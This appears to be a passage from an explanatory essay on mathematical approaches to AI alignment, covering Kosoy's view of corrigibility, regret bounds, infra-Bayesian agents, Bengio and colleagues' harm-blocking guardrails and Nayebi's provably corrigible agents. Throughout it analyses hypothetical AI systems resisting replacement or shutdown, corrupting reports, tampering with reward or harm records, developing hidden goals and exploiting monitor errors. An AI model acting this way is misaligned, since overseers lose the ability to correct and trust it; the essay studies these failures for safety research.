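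The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's behaviour and preferences, from timelines or another source. This information may be incomplete, which gives the designers a reason to improve the AI later. Resisting such a change would violate the principle unless the AI could be confident, across the universes it considers possible, that resistance was harmless. The AI should not be able to conclude this if its information is reliable and the change would help.

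Suppose the designers want to replace the dam engineer's AI with one that has a better theory of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. To prevent this, the old AI would need a plan that stays close to what the engineer might do herself and still ends with her giving a favourable report. Kosoy thinks such a plan is very unlikely to exist. An AI that had corrupted the reports earlier might find a way to prevent the replacement more easily, since its plan would need only to end with a favourable report.

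Another commenter suggested that people interested in corrigibility have a different situation in mind, in which they might know how to make an AI accept correction but not yet what they want it to value. They could then experiment on a system slightly below human level while they worked that out. Kosoy did not think this situation had motivated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which introduced the concept of corrigibility. As Kosoy understands the institute's view, there will be no time for such experiments, so people need a fairly good idea in advance of what to do with a superhuman AI.

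In Kosoy's view, corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI might occasionally be right to resist a change, although in practice resistance would be an enormous warning sign. A corrigible AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed that it needed correcting. Corrigibility gives designers a margin of error, so they can get alignment approximately right and repair the rest. They then have to specify which errors the margin covers and how large these may be. If it covered every possible error, corrigibility would be the same as alignment and just as hard to achieve.

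## What mathematics can establish about alignment

Corrigibility protects people only from errors the designers have allowed for, and every guarantee described so far has a similar limit. Each one holds in a mathematical model, and someone has to judge whether the real system fits that model. Kosoy still thinks alignment requires a mathematical theory of agents, but sceptics doubt that such a theory will describe the systems people actually build.

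### Moving doubt into the assumptions

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares proofs about alignment to proofs in cryptography. For some codes, cryptographers have shown that anyone who can break the code can also factor very large numbers quickly. Messages could still be exposed if factoring turns out to be easy or a user chooses a birthday as the password. But the proof lets people concentrate on a few stated assumptions, whereas in a long informal argument any step may be wrong or depend on something nobody has noticed.

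The delegation theorem helps an owner in the same way. If an agent using Kosoy's algorithm takes a fatal action, then either the advisor might have taken it too, or the agent's list of hypotheses did not include the true one at the time. The owner can study the advisor and the list before switching the agent on.

Kosoy also argues that experiments need a theory to show how far their results extend. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 pumps without an accident. This is good evidence about similar pumps, but it does not by itself show what will happen at a larger plant, or after someone retrains the agent with ten times the computing power. A theory can identify which differences matter, even if it cannot by itself predict accident rates. For example, some regret bounds grow with the diameter, which suggests that an agent tested on pumps with quick repairs may need far longer to learn where repairs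 are slow.

Kosoy makes a more ambitious argument about every feature of intelligent agency that people don't understand. On this argument, an AI system without the feature is probably too weak to protect humanity from hostile AI, and a system with it is probably misaligned, because few of the possible designs are aligned. This seems too quick, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But they could learn from one patient's bad reaction before treating the next, which would be impossible with a trap that affects everyone.

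In 2023 most of this research was still to be done. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

### Whether the theorems describe real learners

One alignment researcher who supports Kosoy's work doubts that such theorems can cover the most capable systems. An ordinary regret proof includes nothing specific to off-switches or deception. It implies that an agent will leave its off-switch alone only because seizing it would lead to a bad score. The researcher could not point to a flaw in this reasoning but found it suspiciously easy.

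The doubt comes mainly from how the agents in these theorems learn. They adjust a probability for each hypothesis on a list, so they can't develop goals other than the one they were given. A system that invents new concepts may have to direct its own thinking, as a person does when searching for a proof, and it may develop new goals in the process. Alignment researchers call it inner misalignment when a system trained on one objective comes to pursue another. If an algorithm can develop such goals and they lower its score, no good regret bound holds for it until its designers have solved that problem, and the proof of a bound would have to address inner misalignment explicitly.

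A valid regret bound for the algorithm would already exclude any hidden goal that lowers the score by much, so this objection does not show that such a bound would be insufficient. The disagreement is about whether anyone can prove one for a very capable algorithm. Kosoy claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that use deep neural networks, has average regret that goes to zero under some natural prior. Theorists cannot yet describe the prior or the convergence rate, so nobody can check how much weight the prior gives to the true environment or whether it covers any traps.

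The models for which efficient algorithms and good bounds exist are also too simple. They have few states or some similarly convenient structure, whereas a world of 100 objects with ten possible conditions each has 10¹⁰⁰ states. Kosoy is looking for a language that describes large worlds through their parts. One candidate describes worlds using both non-interacting parts and processes that run on different time scales. A computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of such a description, but in 2023 this candidate still lacked regret bounds.

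Kosoy considers it plausible that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, already learn according to a suitable prior of this kind. A theory of deep learning might then reveal what the prior is. She gives this work lower priority, partly because many academics already do it and partly because a breakthrough might also make AI systems more capable.

*Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes Kosoy's question about a simplicity prior that computers can handle. The list asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models. Most of its problems concern trained networks directly, such as why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and whether one can predict during training that a model will become deceptive. Wolpert's no-free-lunch problem takes a practical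 form here, because infinitely many functions fit the same training data and differ elsewhere, so the network's built-in biases determine what it does in new situations.

UK AISI also notes that a bound on average regret still allows individual errors. Some methods for supervising AI systems guarantee good behaviour only in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, which is not enough if a single error can be a trap. UK AISI's list therefore includes the problem of whether a system could decline risky questions while keeping its total regret bounded.

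### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Another gap is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This is especially hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. If Alice's hypotheses include an exact simulation of Bob, and his include one of her, each simulation has to contain the other and neither finishes.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can be a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning odds. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set.

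Aryal and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit in which something unknown, perhaps an opponent, resets the arms before every pull. The first arm's chance of paying 1 is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's is between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first arm has paid more for a long time, because an opponent might be luring it. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the possible chances. A uniform prior also favours the second arm, but some other priors favour the first.

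Planning for the worst case requires a new way of learning from observations. Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds and cannot assign odds to them. In both, a lamp lights half the time. If the lamp stays dark, the agent earns 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. If it lights, the agent chooses between X and Y.

| | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, once the lamp is lit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
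| Y, once the lamp is lit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Plan to choose X, before the lamp | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plan to choose Y, before the lamp | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to choose X, but an agent that applied Bayes' rule to each world separately would prefer Y once the lamp was lit, and would abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule also counts what the agent would have earned if the lamp had stayed dark. In world 1 this adds 0.5 to both options, so the agent still compares 0.4 with 0.25 and chooses X.

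Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret bounds for agents with such hypotheses. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment may respond with any distribution that the hypothesis M allows for that action, depending on everything that has happened before. The value of M is the highest expected reward that the agent can guarantee:

value(M) = max over actions a of (min over distributions μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward])

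Regret after T rounds is T · value(M) minus the agent's expected reward. In the bandit above, the value is 0.4. At least one hypothesis must be true, but it can be vague, so this requirement is much weaker than realizability. Several hypotheses can also be true at once. If the second arm always pays at least 0.6 on average and the class includes that hypothesis, an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must earn about 0.6 per round.

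For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, their bound over T episodes grows as H · √(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the bound averages about 1.3 per episode over a million episodes, compared with about 14 for the best earlier bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the algorithm takes too much computing time to be practical, and it is not known whether an efficient one can also achieve a √T bound.

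Without resets, this kind of regret can be zero even when the agent falls into a trap. Suppose a pump earns 0.5 per step until the agent cracks the casing, and 0 at every setting afterwards. A true hypothesis has to cover every possible history, including those in which the pump is cracked, so it must allow a reward of 0 for every setting. Its value is then 0, and an agent that cracks the pump on the first step has zero regret. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes what the agent must know about the world in general, but someone still has to supply the knowledge about traps.

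Aryal and colleagues tested their agent in a simple two-armed bandit problem with possible catastrophes. The first arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent had a prior for how common risky worlds were, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the action they rated highest.

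| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. Where nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made it avoid the better arm almost completely. Its regret there grows in proportion to the number of pulls, so it is not a no-regret agent. The catastrophes were not traps in the strict sense, because the agent could keep earning rewards afterwards.

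The same framework can handle environments that react to an agent's policy, such as Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box containing $1. A predictor puts $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, taking only the closed box pays more on average, and the infra-Bayesian agent made that choice. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

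### Checking each action for harm

In 2024 Dalrymple and co-authors proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a programme for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts: a model of the world, a specification of the unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy leads to them. Bengio and colleagues work on the verifier, in the form of a guardrail that examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if its probability of harm might exceed a threshold.

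A guardrail that averages over theories of the world is not cautious enough. Suppose ten theories are equally likely, and the true one gives a 50% chance of harm while the other nine give none. The average is only 5%. The highest of the ten predictions is never too low, because one of the theories is true, but a guardrail that used the highest prediction from every conceivable theory would block every action. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count.

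When observations are independent of one another, it can pick the theory with the highest product of current probability P and predicted probability of harm h. Call this theory τ̃ and the true one τ*. By the choice of τ̃,

P(τ*) · h(τ*) ≤ P(τ̃) · h(τ̃).

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so P(τ*) is at least P(τ̃). The inequality can then hold only if h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the cautious theory does not understate the harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

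An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so a second theorem drops the assumption of independence. It relies on the fact that the expected value of 1/P(τ*) never rises as data comes in. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δ times its prior probability. The guardrail ranks the theories by current probability. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, and

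true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories

for every action at every step. This is close to the reasoning behind Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst plausible world.

If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and the designers want 99% confidence, they need α below 0.001. If they choose 0.0009 and the most probable theory has a 50% probability, the guardrail may have to keep up to about 770 theories and find the most alarming one before each action.

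The proof requires the true theory to have a positive prior, so it still depends on realizability. If the prior excludes the true theory, the agent's beliefs can settle on theories that are badly wrong about a kind of harm that has never occurred. The bound also covers only one action at a time, so the risk can add up over many actions.

Bengio and colleagues assume that some process produces data about harm, and they leave the construction of this process to future work. Developers therefore don't have to write down everything that counts as harm, which may be impossible. The theories can then include different interpretations of a vague instruction, but the guardrail allows anything that is harmless under all the kept theories.

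The records of harm may also be false, as the rewards were for the robot in the shower. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone *records* it. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so no evidence can favour the true one. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the false theory.

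Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. The agent could see ten features of each arm, but a hidden list, drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities, determined which features produced reward. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

With a very small α, the guardrail from the second theorem blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Values in between gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. However, the theorem covers only very small values of α. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for α above 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005.

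The computations were feasible because there were so few theories. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities, but then the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the estimates. They also suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which might limit unnecessary blocking.

Some researchers consider it an open question whether the larger programme of guaranteed safe AI can succeed. Its advocates point to safety-critical systems that already have quantitative guarantees. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because engineers have much more complete models of those systems than anyone has of the world in which a general AI system would act. If the model leaves out a trap, even a flawless verifier can approve an action that leads into it.

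### Corrigibility as a theorem

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds corrigibility into the agent's objective instead of deriving it from a regret bound. It uses five requirements from Soares et al. (2015). A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing its off-switch, does not try to get itself shut down, builds only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

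He first proves that an agent that maximises a single reward cannot meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward, so it does. The proof assumes that the agent values the altered signal. Kosoy's delegating agent, which assigns zero reward to corrupt states, would have no incentive to do this.

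Nayebi replaces the single reward with five separate scores and gives the safety scores much larger weights. The weights below are one choice that meets his conditions if the smallest possible side effect counts as 0.1.

| Score | What raises it | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a person's approval | −1 to 1 | 120 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off-switch usable | −1 to 0 | 60 |
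| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 50 |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals achievable | −1 to 0 | 40 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

His first theorem concerns a game of one round in which the agent can act, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or shut itself down. It states that the best policy is to wait, tell the truth, avoid side effects and only then pursue the task. An agent that acts without approval loses 240 on the first of its five scores. The other four can make up at most 60 + 100 + 40 + 2 = 202, so the agent waits. A side effect of 0.1 lowers its total by 4, which is more than the 2 it could gain on the task.

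Much of this follows directly from the choice of scores, since an agent that gets its largest reward for waiting will wait. The score for switch access, as defined, contributes nothing. The off-switch counts as working if a person's refusal leads to a shutdown state, but every state that follows a refusal is defined as a shutdown state, so the switch counts as working even if the agent has cut the wire.

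Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. An agent may wait for approval and then cause harm because a careless person approved the action. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent in general. His agent is beneficial on average if shutting down is not harmful in itself and people always refuse approval when the action looks worse than shutdown.

In practice the agent has to learn the scores. For one round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes side effects is at most

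C · (planning error + 4 · error in the learned scores).

For the weights above, C is about 0.53, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a risk of at most about 0.5%. But the error in the learned scores is the largest error in *any* possible history, including histories unlike anything in the training data, and good average accuracy on a test does not establish that this largest error is small.

The theorem for many rounds has a much more restrictive condition. It requires certain safety margins to be larger than

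2 · (sum of the weights) · γ/(1 − γ),

where the task weight is multiplied by the largest task reward. The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight for low impact. The sum is more than four times that weight, because the three weights above it are all larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9, whatever weights the designers choose. The agent's planning horizon is then less than 1.13 steps. The bound on the risk of failure also grows at least ninefold with each additional round. For ten rounds, it multiplies the errors by more than 400 million.

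So the theorem applies to long tasks only if the agent hardly looks beyond the present step. Nayebi says the remaining work is mainly to learn accurate scores, but an agent that plans ahead would also need a different theorem.

### What undecidability leaves open

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has altered. He proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. If such a checker existed, one could take any program and build an agent that runs it, does nothing in the meantime, and commits one forbidden act if the program finishes. Running the checker on this agent would reveal whether the program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. Access to the results of a more powerful supervision method does not help, because the same argument applies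 to agents that also have that access.

In the two-button problem, the agent lacks information about its environment, whereas this obstacle remains even though the checker has the complete code of both the agent and the environment. Both theorems still allow guarantees under assumptions. Nobody can check every possible agent, but it is easy to prove that an agent whose whole program is "switch on the lamp and stop" will never touch the off-switch. Designers can run only agents that come with such a proof. Nayebi may be right to doubt that people will accept this restriction, but that is a prediction about people and not part of the theorem.

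Impossibility theorems about human goals should be read the same way. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, so designers have to add normative assumptions. In other work, Nayebi found that aligning agents becomes intractable if the number of objectives grows too large, even for agents with unlimited computing power. He takes this as a reason to give an agent a small set of objectives, and he proposes the five scores as such a set.

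He also argues that checking becomes feasible if the checker looks only at the first H steps. According to his theorem, a randomised algorithm can then determine in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero. The developer could prove the result to an auditor without revealing the model's weights or its users' data.

Read literally, this claim is too strong for agents that act at random. Suppose an agent sets a panel of switches by coin toss and commits a forbidden act if and only if the setting satisfies every rule on a list. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when no setting satisfies all the rules. A fast way to check whether that probability is zero would therefore solve 3SAT, the NP-hard problem behind the earlier switch example, and few computer scientists believe any fast algorithm can do that.

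Simulation can establish a weaker claim than a proof can. If 3,000 independent runs of H steps contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation within H steps is below 0.1%. This bound applies to the real environment only if the simulation matches it. It also doesn't cover later steps, so an agent that commits its first violation at step H + 1 would pass every run.
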